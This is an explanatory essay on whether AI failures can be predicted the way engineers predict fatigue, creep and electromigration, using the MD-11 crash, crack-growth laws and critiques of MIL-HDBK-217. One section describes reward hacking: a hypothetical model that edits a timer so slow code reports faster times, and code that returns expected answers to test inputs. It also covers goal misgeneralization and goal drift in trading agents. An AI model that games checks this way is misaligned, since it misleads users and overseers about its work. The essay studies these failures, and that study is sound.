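# Can the failures of AI systems be predicted the way engineers predict fatigue, corrosion and wear?

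## What does it mean to know how something fails?

Reliability engineering is the study of how products fail, how often, and after how long. Some of its methods are purely statistical. Engineers count the failures in a large population and use the count to predict future failures. In other methods, called physics of failure, engineers start with the process that destroys a part, such as crack growth, and calculate from the loads and the material how long the part will last. Airlines, power companies and chip makers use these predictions to schedule inspections and replacements. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI systems, also fail, sometimes in ways their makers did not foresee. Whether anyone could predict those failures in a comparable way is an open question, and the answer depends first on what engineers mean when they claim to know how something fails.

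Two cases show the gap between the fields. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of an MD-11 cargo jet tore away from the wing during take-off at Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed fifteen people. The fitting that held the engine's pylon to the wing had cracked. Cracks of this kind lengthen a little with each flight, and engineers can calculate the growth. Aerospace Testing International, a trade magazine, describes how the Southwest Research Institute did this for the T-38, a US Air Force trainer, to decide when mechanics should look for cracks. The second case, from AI, is invented but realistic. A developer tests a language model (a neural network that produces text, including computer code) on hundreds of programming tasks, and it passes. A customer then asks it to make a slow program run faster. The model edits the timer, so the program reports a shorter time but runs as slowly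 as before. Before this happened, technicians had no agreed quantity to measure inside the model that was comparable to the length of a crack.

### Mode, mechanism, cause and effect

Engineers distinguish between a failure's mode, mechanism, activating cause and effect. The failure mode is the observable way in which something fails. DOE (1993), a US Department of Energy standard, gives the examples of a pump that fails to run and a circuit breaker that fails to open. Under this standard, a mode describes what happened, not why. The failure mechanism is the process that produces the mode. *MIL-STD-790G*, a US military standard for electronic and fibre-optic parts, adds the activating cause, which is the stress, such as heat or vibration, that starts the mechanism. The effect is what the failure does to the rest of the machine.

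The MD-11 fitting has all four. It is two pieces bolted together, with lugs (thick metal eyes) that hold a spherical bearing. The mode was a break in the bearing's outer ring, or race, which had split into two parts, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. The mechanism was fatigue. Cracks had started around the whole edge of a groove on the inside of the race and grown outwards through the metal. Repeated loading drives fatigue, so the activating cause was the loads of flight. The effect was not well understood. In 2011 Boeing had told operators of four earlier race failures on three aircraft, all of which began at the same groove, and had judged that such a failure would not endanger a flight. It had also designed a race without the groove, but did not forbid the old type as a replacement.

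*UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that officials from Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), acknowledged at hearings in May 2026 that they had not realised a broken bearing could lead to broken lugs. This mattered because the expected effect of a failure determines how closely anyone watches for it. A systems safety engineer explains in AVweb's *Guest Post* that parts whose fatigue failure could be catastrophic get stricter analysis and, as a rule, more frequent inspection, and that the MD-11's designers had put the pylon lugs in a lower class. UPS, which operated the aircraft, never required detailed inspections of the bearing and blames Boeing's assessment. The NTSB did not expect to publish its final report before late 2026 or early 2027.

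Engineers can also know what a defect is and what it could lead to without knowing its cause. When inspectors found cracks in the frame fittings of Boeing 737s, near where the wing joins the fuselage, the FAA knew that the cracks could, at worst, lead to loss of control, but it did not have a settled cause. Its order covering 1,911 US aircraft, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), required airlines to report their findings so that Boeing could better understand the "nature, cause, and extent of the cracking". Inspections went ahead without that understanding, but the agency had no final remedy and described the order as interim.

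### How failures spread over time

A mechanism concerns one part, but an operator with a thousand parts also wants to know how many will fail next month. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next short interval, given survival so far, per unit of time. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives it as

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

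where F(t) is the share of the population that has failed by time t and f(t) is the rate at which that share is growing. Dividing by the survivors matters. If 1,000 pumps are still working at the start of a 720-hour month and 5 fail during it, the estimate is 5 / (1,000 × 720), or about 7 failures per million hours. The pumps that broke earlier no longer count. Strictly, the term applies to items that people replace rather than repair; for machines that return to service, engineers use a rate of occurrence of failures.

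The hazard rate of many products falls, levels off and then rises as they age, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. IEEE's reference page *Failure Rate* attributes each phase to a different kind of cause. The rate falls at first because badly made units break early and leave the population. It stays roughly constant while most failures come from outside shocks, which are equally likely to strike old and new units. It rises once fatigue, corrosion and other accumulated damage cause more and more units to fail. According to Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology*, manufacturers rarely have enough early and late failure data to fit a real bathtub curve to a product, so they estimate one from models.

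A common model, the Weibull distribution, covers all three forms by varying one parameter. The probability of failure by time t is F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^γ), where α is a time scale and γ the shape. The hazard rate falls if γ is below 1, stays constant if γ equals 1 and rises if γ is above 1. NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with α = 8,000 hours and γ = 1.5. At 800 hours of use a year, about 30% of the pumps fail within five years, and the hazard rate at the end of the fifth year is a little more than twice the rate at the end of the first. The model doesn't include the reasons fuel pumps fail. A hazard rate describes a population under the conditions in which the data were collected, and a change of fuel or climate could alter it without warning.

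*Degradation and Failure Mechanisms of Complex Systems* (Parhizkar, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) sorts most mechanical, thermal and chemical failure mechanisms into wear-out and overstress. In wear-out, damage accumulates until it crosses a threshold. Examples are fatigue from repeated loads within the design limits, creep (slow, permanent stretching under a steady load) and corrosion (loss of metal through chemical reactions). In overstress, conditions exceed what the part was built for and it fails suddenly, as when rapid cooling cracks a casting. Engineers can measure wear-out damage as it accumulates, but for pure overstress they can only compare the part's strength with the worst load anyone expects.

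Real failures often combine fatigue and overstress. On the broken MD-11 race, fatigue accounted for about 75% of the fracture surface and overstress for the rest. The lugs also had fatigue cracks, and Aviation Week places their final fracture just after the aircraft's nose lifted, when tension on the cracked lug was highest. Every take-off includes that moment, and the flight recorder showed the aircraft and its engines performing normally until then. An ordinary load was enough to overstress the lugs because too little sound metal was left to carry it.

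### How a neural network comes to have goals

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for using them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this cycle an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained this way on ordinary text to predict the next fragment of a passage.

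Later stages of training usually add a reward, a number that scores a whole answer or attempt at a task. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers may want honest and useful programming work, but that is hard to write as a formula, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for it, such as whether the code passes a set of tests or what grade the answer gets from a second network trained on people's ratings. Engineers choose the data, the score and the procedure, but nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows, so there is no drawing of it to consult. The weights also don't wear out with use, so the network's failures are systematic, meaning that they recur whenever the same conditions recur.

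Researchers have named several ways such a system can come to pursue the wrong goal. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a program might learn to find the exit in a computer game whose training levels always have a green lamp beside the exit. If the lamp is then moved, the program may skilfully make its way to the lamp and ignore the exit. The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels both goals led to the same place and earned the same reward. The failure begins with a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use.

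Reward hacking results from a fault in the reward, which is a proxy for what the designers want. The system increases the reward in ways that do not serve the designers' aims, or that damage them. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes the tests can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. This failure can appear during training, without any change in conditions.

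An AI agent is a language model that takes many actions in succession, often with software tools. Goal drift is its gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long run. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents traded shares in a simulation, with instructions to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it, but when the experimenters gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in its direction. An earlier study, *Technical Report* (2025), found some drift in every agent it evaluated and traced part of it to a growing tendency to continue the patterns in the preceding text. In both experiments, the drift arose from what had accumulated in the agent's working record, while the model's weights stayed the same.

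The distinction between mode and mechanism matters as much for AI systems as it does for a pylon. The model that altered the timer shows one failure mode, which could have arisen in at least three ways. Its training may have rewarded short reported times, and it may have already learned that tampering earned reward. Or the timer may have been out of reach in training, so that lower readings always came from faster programs, and the model learned to pursue lower readings. Or it may have started with honest improvements and slid into tampering after hours of failed attempts. A better score would address the first cause, more varied training the second, and shorter runs or fresh reminders of the task the third. An observer who sees only the altered timer cannot tell which cause applies. The names for AI failures are also looser than "fatigue". Each describes a kind of behaviour and roughly how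 it arises, but nobody has yet shown that any of them refers to a single process.

### What a well-understood mechanism supplies

When engineers understand a failure mechanism well, they have five things: a named process, a damage variable, a quantitative law, a known range of validity, and a precursor that leaves time to act. Few mechanisms meet all five criteria perfectly, as the aircraft cases show, but together they are a fair standard for judging any claim that the failures of AI systems can be predicted in the same way.

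Naming the process behind a failure lets engineers apply what they learn from one case to another. Fatigue in a bearing race is the same process as fatigue in a cockpit beam, so laboratory findings about one help with the other. This works only if the name refers to a single process. NIST advises analysts to separate failure data by type before fitting a model, because a change in temperature or voltage speeds up different mechanisms by different amounts, and a figure pooled across them doesn't accurately describe any of them.

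The damage variable is a measurable quantity that tracks how far the failure process has gone. For fatigue, it is usually crack length. Age is a poor substitute, since two aircraft with the same number of flights may have cracks of very different sizes. Measurements can also be wrong. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) added ultrasonic checks to the visual ones on the 737 fittings. One airline objected that the new method might signal cracks that did not exist, and asked to monitor such signals rather than replace the part before the next flight. The agency refused because it lacked data showing that the delay would be safe.

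A law then connects the conditions of use with the time to failure. One of the oldest is the Arrhenius model, which applies to many chemical mechanisms in electronics:

time to failure = A × exp(ΔH / kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, A is a scaling factor and ΔH is the activation energy, which depends on the mechanism and the material. If ΔH is 0.5 electronvolts, a part lasts 133 times as long at 25°C as at 125°C, so a failure after 1,000 hours in a test oven corresponds to about 15 years at room temperature. If ΔH is 1.0 electronvolts, the factor is 17,597 and the same test result corresponds to about 2,000 years. Because the estimate depends so heavily on ΔH, the equation is of little use to someone who has misidentified the mechanism.

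It is also of little use outside its range. The Arrhenius equation applies to chemical reactions, diffusion and migration, but not to mechanical fatigue. The oven test is valid only if heat causes the same failures as normal use, but sooner. The range also depends on how people use the equipment, as well as on physical conditions. In a paper on structural failures in the US Air Force, John W. Lincoln recounts that the training command changed how it flew the T-38 without telling the maintenance engineers. They left the inspection intervals unchanged, and a T-38 failed. According to AVweb's *Pickle Fork AD Applies To All 737NGs*, the 737 fittings were expected to last 90,000 flights but cracked before 40,000. The FAA first had airlines repeat the inspection at least every 3,500 flights, then shortened that interval after returned parts and reports showed it was too long.

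The last requirement is a precursor, a change that can be detected early enough to act before the failure. Lincoln draws the point from the 1973 crash of an F-4 fighter at Nellis Air Force Base. Designers had counted on a second part to carry the load if the first one broke. The accident convinced the Air Force that such a design is safe only if inspectors find the broken part before its backup fails too. The MD-11 bearing had a precursor. Once a race had split, its halves could slide out past the face of the lugs, where a mechanic could see them, and Boeing had described this sign to operators in 2011. But FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet* reports that mechanics last did the scheduled visual inspection of that mount in October 2021, on a 72-month cycle. The aircraft crashed at 21,043 flight cycles, and the detailed inspection of the lugs was not due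 until 29,200.

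## How does a known mechanism yield a life prediction and an inspection schedule?

To schedule inspections for a part that fails by fatigue, an engineer needs to know the smallest crack an inspector can reliably find, and how many more loadings the part will survive once a crack reaches that size. Engineers determine the crack size through trials with inspectors. They calculate the number of loadings from a little theory and a lot of laboratory testing.

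### How a crack starts and grows

Fatigue begins with initiation. Repeated loading makes small regions of metal slip back and forth, usually at the surface, where a scratch, a corrosion pit or the edge of a hole concentrates the stress. A crack forms after enough load cycles, each of which is one rise and fall of the load. In the next stage, stable growth, each cycle extends the crack slightly, often by far less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The part fractures suddenly when the remaining metal can no longer carry the load.

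The part's strength falls unevenly through these stages. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report by two United Airlines maintenance specialists for the US Department of Defense, describes a part whose strength hardly changes until a crack is visible and then drops faster and faster. A strength test shortly before the crack appeared would show almost no loss.

### Stress-life curves

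The oldest way to predict fatigue life is to break a large number of specimens. Technicians load each one over and over at a fixed stress range S, count the cycles N until it fails, and plot the results as a stress-life curve. For many metals the points lie near a straight line on logarithmic axes, over much of the range, so that

N = A × S^(−k)

where A and k come from the tests. If k is 5, raising the stress range by 10% shortens the life by about 38%. Loads on a real part vary, and a common way to add them up is Miner's rule, which treats every cycle as using up 1/N of the life at its own stress. Suppose a part would last 100,000 cycles at a high stress or a million at a lower one. Then 50,000 high-stress cycles and 500,000 low-stress ones should together exhaust it. The rule takes no account of the order in which the loads arrive, although the order can matter.

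A stress-life curve gives a total life, combining crack initiation and growth, so it suits setting a retirement age, or safe life. Apparently identical specimens can fail at very different ages under the same load, and the retirement age has to protect the weakest. FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), guidance for makers of large aircraft, usually starts by dividing the tested life by three. A part that survived 60,000 simulated landings would start with a limit of 20,000, which the maker then adjusts for the number of specimens and the severity of the test loads. To use this divisor, makers must show, from similar parts in service, that they understand how the part carries load and how it could fail. Otherwise, they must justify a divisor of at least three. Test data on long-lived parts are usually too sparse to fit a probability distribution, and Nowlan and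 Heap call the divisor of their day "conservatively large" and "arbitrary".

### Calculating the growth of a crack

Fracture mechanics deals with the crack itself. The stress near its tip depends on both the load and the crack's length, and engineers combine the two in a single quantity, the stress intensity K. For a crack through the middle of a wide plate, with its length a measured from the centre to one tip, elasticity theory gives the change in K over one cycle as

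ΔK = Δσ√(πa)

where Δσ is the stress range. Other shapes need a correction factor. The usefulness of ΔK is that a short crack under a heavy load and a long crack under a light one grow at about the same rate if their ΔK is the same. Measurements on a laboratory specimen therefore apply to an aircraft part of a different size and shape.

The growth rate itself usually follows the Paris law, named after the American engineer Paul Paris:

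da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here da/dN is the crack growth per cycle. Engineers calculate ΔK from elasticity theory, but researchers found the power law in test results and fitted the constants C and m to them. These constants change with the material, the temperature, the surroundings and the ratio of the lowest load to the highest.

An illustrative plate shows how the law becomes a life. Let m = 3 and C = 10^(−11), with growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m (megapascals times the square root of a metre). Let the stress rise from zero to 100 MPa and back in every cycle. When the crack is 1 mm long, ΔK is 5.6 and the tip advances by about 1.8 millionths of a millimetre per cycle. At 25 mm, ΔK is 28 and the crack grows 125 times as fast. Suppose this metal breaks at a stress intensity of about 28, so that 25 mm is the critical length. Adding up the cycles needed for each small step of growth gives,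 when m is 3,

N = 2 / (C × Δσ³ × π^1.5) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c)

where a₀ is the starting length and a_c the critical length, both in metres. The part before the bracket comes to about 35,900. For growth from 1 mm to 25 mm the bracket is 31.6 − 6.3, and the plate lasts about 909,000 cycles. If inspectors can detect a crack only once it reaches 5 mm, about 281,000 of those cycles remain. More than two-thirds of the growth takes place out of their reach, and the final doubling in length, from 12.5 mm to 25 mm, takes only a tenth of the total.

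In this formula, life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress. If the loads are 10% higher than the engineer assumed, the life shrinks by a quarter, to about 683,000 cycles, and the part of it that inspectors can use shrinks to about 211,000. The true loss is slightly larger, because a more heavily loaded plate also breaks at a shorter crack length. Harder flying alone can shorten an aircraft's life in this way, as it did for the T-38 trainers.

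The Paris law also has limits. A long crack barely grows below a threshold value of ΔK, and close to fracture it grows faster than the law predicts. Very short cracks can also grow faster than predicted. A single heavy load can slow a crack's growth for many cycles by leaving a zone of compressed metal around its tip. For these reasons the FAA expects aircraft makers to support their calculations with crack-growth tests, and to base the assumed loads on measured records of gusts, manoeuvres, landings and cabin pressurisation.

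### From crack growth to inspections

In damage-tolerant design, engineers assume the structure will crack and show that it can carry its loads until someone finds the damage. The approach spread after several fatal accidents, and the FAA's *AC 25.571-1* (1978) describes it as required for large aircraft unless it is impractical. Landing gear is the standard exception and still has retirement ages.

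For the illustrative plate, an inspection every 140,000 cycles gives two chances to find the crack between 5 mm and 25 mm, but the margin is thin. If an inspection falls just before the crack reaches 5 mm, the crack will be about 9.5 mm long at the next inspection and 24.8 mm long at the one after, with fewer than a thousand cycles left. With 10% more stress, the same schedule guarantees only one chance.

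People and instruments can miss a crack even when an inspection is well timed. The probability of detection is the chance that a given method finds a crack of a given size under working conditions. Engineers estimate it by having inspectors examine specimens with known cracks, and they often treat a crack as detectable if inspectors find cracks of that size 90% of the time. If misses were independent, two inspections would both miss one such crack in a hundred. They may not be independent, since a bracket that hides a crack from one mechanic will probably hide it from the next.

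Better detection can extend the usable interval more than tougher metal can. If inspectors could find 2 mm cracks in the plate, the interval would roughly double, to 576,000 cycles. A tougher metal that cracked at the same rate but did not fracture until the crack reached 50 mm would extend it only to 347,000, because long cracks grow so fast.

The engineer also has to decide when inspections should begin. If a structure has no backup, or if inspectors could not reliably find a broken part before its backup failed, the FAA tells makers to assume that the part already has the largest flaw that manufacture or handling is likely to have caused, and to calculate crack growth from there. In the plate, a 1 mm factory flaw would become detectable after about 628,000 cycles. Until inspectors find the damage, the cracked structure must still withstand its limit load, the highest load its designers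 expect in service. An intact structure must bear at least 1.5 times that load without collapsing.

Actual schedules mix such calculations with judgement. Douglas designed the DC-10 airliner so that its structure would fly for 120,000 hours, on average, before a fatigue crack appeared. Nowlan and Heap set out a scale, drawn from airline practice, for turning such a goal into inspection intervals. On their scale, a part whose cracks take 15,000 hours to reach critical length gets an inspection every 5,000 hours, which gives three chances to find a crack. Inspections also begin long before test results would suggest, because a badly made joint can deteriorate in a fraction of its intended life. In one design, a missing bevel let the edge of a metal angle gouge the piece beside it. The discovery of one such joint led to an immediate inspection of the whole fleet, which found only a few more.

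Inspection can also fail when many small cracks grow at once, for example along a row of rivets. Each may be too short to find reliably, but together they can weaken the structure as much as one long crack. The FAA calls this widespread fatigue damage and does not let makers rely on inspection alone to control it. The maker must set a limit of validity, a number of flights or hours beyond which the aircraft may not operate, and support it with a full-scale fatigue test. Airlines may begin flying before the test ends, but no aircraft may exceed half the cycles that the test structure has completed, so 40,000 simulated flights would allow 20,000 real ones. An operator that wants to fly an aircraft past the final limit needs new evidence, even if inspections have found no cracks.

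### Creep, electromigration and heat-driven ageing

Laws for heat-driven mechanisms also combine theory and experiment. In the Arrhenius model of ageing, the exponential form comes from a theory of how often atoms gain enough thermal energy to react or move. Technicians find the scaling factor A and the activation energy ΔH by running parts in ovens at several temperatures and fitting a line to the failure times.

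Creep, the slow stretching of a loaded part, speeds up with both temperature and stress. For parts such as turbine blades and boiler tubes, engineers often use the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

T is the absolute temperature, t is the time to rupture in hours, and C is a constant, unrelated to the one in the Paris law, that is close to 20 for many steels. The form follows from the Arrhenius equation if stress changes only the activation energy, in which case P depends on stress alone. Engineers fit C and the curve linking P to stress to test data. A laboratory can then use short tests at high temperature to estimate a long life at a lower one. With C = 20, a part that lasts 10,000 hours at 600°C would last only about 2,900 hours at 620°C under the same stress. The estimate is unsafe if the metal's internal structure changes slowly in service, because a short test would end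 before the change began.

Electromigration affects the fine metal wiring in computer chips. Parhizkar and colleagues describe it as the movement of metal ions through transfers of momentum: electrons flowing through a wire push its atoms along, until a gap opens or displaced metal causes a short circuit. Black's equation gives the median time to failure:

time to failure = A × j^(−n) × exp(ΔH / kT)

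where j is the current density, the current per unit of the wire's cross-section. The temperature term is the Arrhenius one. James Black, who proposed the equation in the 1960s, argued for n = 2, but engineers now generally fit n to their own tests and often get values between 1 and 2. The difference matters when they extrapolate. If a chip maker tests wires at ten times the normal current density, the predicted life in normal use is 100 times the tested life if n is 2, but only ten times if n is 1, even before any correction for temperature.

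All of these laws need measurements as well as theory to predict a part's life. Theory identifies the quantities that matter and sometimes the form of the equation. The constants are specific to a material and process, so a manufacturer who changes the alloy has to measure them again.

### The interval between warning and failure

Mechanics can also schedule inspections without a growth law, if the part gives a usable warning. Nowlan and Heap distinguish a potential failure, their term for a precursor, from a functional failure, in which the part stops doing its job. Maintenance engineers call the time between the two the P–F interval. The time between inspections has to be shorter than this interval by at least the time needed for the repair.

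Nowlan and Heap set three conditions for such inspections. It must be possible to detect that a part is losing its resistance to a specific failure mode. It must also be possible to define the condition that calls for action clearly enough that two mechanics looking at the same part would make the same decision. And the time from that condition to the breakdown must be reasonably consistent. If some parts lasted ten hours after reaching that condition and others lasted ten thousand, no affordable schedule would protect them all.

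In one of their examples, 24 bolts held an air seal between two turbine stages in a type of jet engine. Broken bolts stayed trapped in the seal, and a mechanic could hear them rattle when turning the turbine slowly by hand. With three or fewer broken bolts, the engine could stay in service. With four or more, mechanics had to inspect the inside with a borescope, a thin optical probe, within 75 hours. Hot gas gradually burned away the guide vanes in the Boeing 747's engines, and the time until the next inspection depended on the damage. It was due in 600 hours for a hole up to half an inch across, 200 hours for one up to three-quarters of an inch, and 75 hours for one up to an inch.

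Inspections like these also waste less than retiring every part at a fixed age, because each part stays in use until its own condition requires replacement.

### The airline study of failure and age

For decades, airlines had relied mainly on overhauling equipment at fixed ages, on the assumption that anything mechanical wears out and that more frequent overhauls make it safer. Nowlan and Heap report that when United Airlines plotted the chance of failure against age for its aircraft components, only 4% of item types followed the full bathtub curve. Another 2% had a steady or slowly rising failure rate and then a clear wear-out phase, and 5% became gradually more likely to fail without any identifiable wear-out age. The other 89% showed no such rise, apart from changes early in life, so age limits might be justified for only about 11% of item types.

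This is consistent with the physics of fatigue. The items that wore out included tyres, brake pads, compressor blades and all parts of the airframe. These are simple items, with one or a few dominant ways of failing. An engine has dozens of ways of failing, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread over its whole life. Of 50 newly installed engines that United followed for 2,000 hours, 21 failed, the earliest at 4 hours and the latest at 1,986. Rebuilding such a machine at a fixed age removes a few worn parts and many sound ones, and can introduce new faults.

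Even when failures become more common with age, an age limit may not be worthwhile. For one Boeing 737 engine whose failure rate rose slowly, Nowlan and Heap calculated 552 failures per million hours with no limit. Overhauling every engine that reached 2,000 hours would reduce that to 416, but would also send 302 working engines to the workshop. The airline would avoid about 136 failures but send 166 more engines to the workshop overall.

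Taking equipment apart did not reliably show how much life it had left, either. In 1959 inspectors examined two types of piston engine that had reached their overhaul limits. They judged the Pratt & Whitney engine's parts too worn for a longer limit, but the Wright engine looked fit for one. United's statisticians saw no reason to expect an abrupt change in either engine, and the airline extended both limits. It eventually let the Pratt & Whitney engine run for 3,300 hours between overhauls, although the inspectors objected to each extension.

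Because of findings like these, airlines stopped using fixed overhauls as the normal way to maintain an airliner. A joint group from the FAA and the airlines concluded in 1961 that reliability and the time between overhauls were not necessarily connected. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, drawn up under the old policy, scheduled overhauls for 339 items. The programme for the later DC-10 scheduled them for only seven, not including the engine. Airlines replaced many overhauls with inspections for specific signs of trouble, kept age limits for parts that needed them, and let other items run until they failed if the failure was harmless.

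Nowlan and Heap report that reliability did not decline. They worked for the airline that had pioneered the change, but later naval data are consistent with their report. *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, by SUBMEPP, the office that plans submarine maintenance, reports that most of the components it studied showed no relationship between overhaul time and reliability. SUBMEPP did not count a component as wearing out if its failure rate would take 33 years or more to rise from 10% to 20% a year, so the components it classed as not wearing out include some that age too slowly to affect the schedule.

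The 89% is also a share of item types, not of failures or accidents, and it describes equipment that mechanics were already maintaining. The most dangerous failures are largely missing from such statistics because, as Nowlan and Heap point out, an airline acts after the first serious failure, or the first few, and so never collects enough to plot a curve. For parts whose failure is that dangerous, operators have to rely on the manufacturer's fatigue tests, crack-growth calculations, and inspections timed to find a crack before it reaches its critical length.

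## Which predicts better, the physics of failure or tables of past failure rates?

Aircraft engineers can calculate crack growth for a few critical parts. A radar set contains thousands of small parts of many types, so the engineers who had to predict its reliability in the 1950s mostly looked up how often each type of part had failed in the past and added the rates together. Supporters of physics of failure have objected to this method for decades, and the dispute has produced a useful record of how predictions compared with actual failures in service.

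### From vacuum tubes to a military handbook

Vacuum tubes were the least reliable parts of electronic equipment during the Second World War, and military buyers came to want an estimate of a device's reliability before anyone built it. In November 1956 RCA, a large tube manufacturer, published formulas for the failure rates of parts in a report, TR-1100. According to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, the government wanted a standard method because buyers could not compare predictions if each supplier used its own data. VITA Technologies, another trade magazine, dates the first edition of the military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 to 1961. RCA (1969) claimed that its techniques had become the standard for the Defense Department and industry.

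The 1965 revision of MIL-HDBK-217 gave every single-chip integrated circuit the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, regardless of its design, maker or use. Contracts often specified the handbook, and other sources of failure rates gradually disappeared, according to *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015). Physics-of-failure researchers held their first symposium in 1962. Some of them later developed models for the handbook, but opponents dismissed these as too complex and unrealistic.

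### How to build a handbook prediction

For a common type of transistor, the formula is

λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE

where λp is the predicted failure rate and λb is a base rate from the handbook's tables. The five multipliers adjust it for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Analysts derive such numbers by regression, which means fitting a formula to past failure records.

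Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base rate is 0.002 failures per million hours and the multipliers are 2, 1.5, 0.5, 2 and 5. The transistor's predicted rate is then 0.03. The engineer does the same for every other part and adds up the results:

| Part | Number | Failures per million hours, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 40 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| Resistors | 200 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
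| Microcircuits | 20 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Board, solder joints and connectors | – | – | 1.0 |
| Whole assembly | | | 5.0 |

Adding the rates makes sense if the failure of any one part stops the assembly. The method also treats the hazard rate as constant, so the mean time between failures is one million hours divided by five, or 200,000 hours (about 23 years). At that rate, about 96% of assemblies would survive their first year, but only 37% would reach 23 years. An operator who kept 1,000 of them running continuously, and replaced each one as it failed, would expect 44 failures a year, the same number in the twentieth year as in the first.

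### Predictions compared with results

The critique by Peter and his co-authors is an appendix to a National Academies volume on the reliability of US defence systems. The appendix is credited to them rather than to the expert panel behind the volume, but *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2018) reports that the panel also found "grave deficiencies" in the handbook and its successors. The critics are not neutral, because their centre at the University of Maryland has developed physics-of-failure software, but much of their evidence comes from other organisations, including the US Army.

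One set of results comes from a 1987 test of nine vendors' versions of SINCGARS, a military radio. The figures are mean hours between failures:

| Vendor | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

Vendors D and E had the same prediction, but D's radio ran twelve times as long between failures. The rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 if they put the vendors in the same order and about 0 if the orders were unrelated, is roughly 0.54. With only nine radios, chance could easily produce a figure that high. A buyer who chose the radio with the highest prediction would have got the second-best one, but a buyer who chose G over F would have given up a radio that ran almost fifteen times as long between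 failures.

A later Army survey covered military systems from communications devices to missile launchers. Every prediction overstated the time between failures, by factors from 1.2 to 218. At the worst ratio, a system predicted to run 10,000 hours between failures would run about 46. The survey also tested whether the predictions ranked the systems correctly, and concluded that they could not be used to compare systems.

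Commercial equipment and airliner electronics, by contrast, often lasted longer than predicted. An aircraft yaw damper ran for 55,993 hours between failures against a predicted 4,600, though an audio selector ran for only 6,706 against a predicted 12,400. Tandem, which made computers for banks and stock exchanges, found that its products consistently outlasted predictions by factors of 1.5 to 5. (Peter and colleagues describe the Tandem results as worse than predicted in their text, but their own table agrees with the account in Pandian and colleagues.) Because predictions can be too high or too low, an engineer can't correct them with a standard safety margin.

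Handbooks also disagree with one another. For a memory board with 70 chips, Electronics Cooling reports predictions ranging from 700 failures per billion hours (about one every 163 years of operation) to 4,240,460 (about one every ten days).

### Why the tables go wrong

One problem is that the handbook, last substantially revised in 1995, is out of date. New devices took roughly five to eight years to be added, while a phone or laptop may be on the market for only two to five. Engineers therefore had to use figures for older parts or extend a formula beyond its data. Extending a model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips gave a mean time between failures of 13 seconds.

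A failure rate that isn't tied to a mechanism is a poor guide to new conditions, so newer data would not have fixed the method. Chips can fail through several heat-driven mechanisms, with activation energies from about 0.3 to over 2 electronvolts. Heat therefore speeds them up by very different amounts, and a single temperature multiplier can't represent them all.

The handbook method predicts fewer failures at lower steady temperatures but has no input for temperature changes. To meet a limit derived from it, designers of the US Army's Comanche helicopter at one time needed to cool the rails that held the electronics to as low as −40°C. The cooling improved the predicted reliability, but it also created temperature cycles that were known to cause standing water and new kinds of failure.

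The multipliers also treat each load as independent of the others, but a part that dissipates more power gets hotter, and heat changes its electrical behaviour. Pandian and colleagues also object that there is no clear procedure for choosing the quality multiplier. In a comparison with 300,000 hours of service data from an airborne radar, the choices ran from 0.25 to 10, a forty-fold range wide enough to turn a pessimistic prediction into an optimistic one.

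Tests on semiconductors also contradicted the assumption of a constant hazard rate, because failure rates kept falling for thousands of hours. Two organisations with their own prediction methods responded by extending the early-failure period, one to 10,000 hours and the other to 100,000, which is more than 11 years of continuous use. In two surveys from the 1990s, only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems were attributed to parts, with the rest due to causes such as design, manufacturing and software. A table of part failure rates would miss most of these failures even if every entry were correct.

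### Calculating from mechanisms instead

A physics-of-failure analysis begins with the conditions the product will meet, such as temperature, humidity, vibration and shock. Engineers calculate the stresses these conditions put on each material and joint. They work out where the product could fail and by what mechanism, then use a suitable degradation law to estimate the time to each failure, allowing for variation in materials and manufacture. The shortest of these times limits the product's life.

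Suppose a controller's solder joints should last 12 years before temperature cycles crack them, its contacts 25 years before they corrode, and its chip wiring 40 years. The predicted life is 12 years because the solder fails first, so better wiring would not extend it. If a customer moves the controller from an office to a vehicle, an engineer using the physics of failure recalculates the solder life for larger temperature swings. An engineer using a handbook of past failure rates would pick a different environment multiplier, which covers a broad class of settings and does not identify the joint that will fail.

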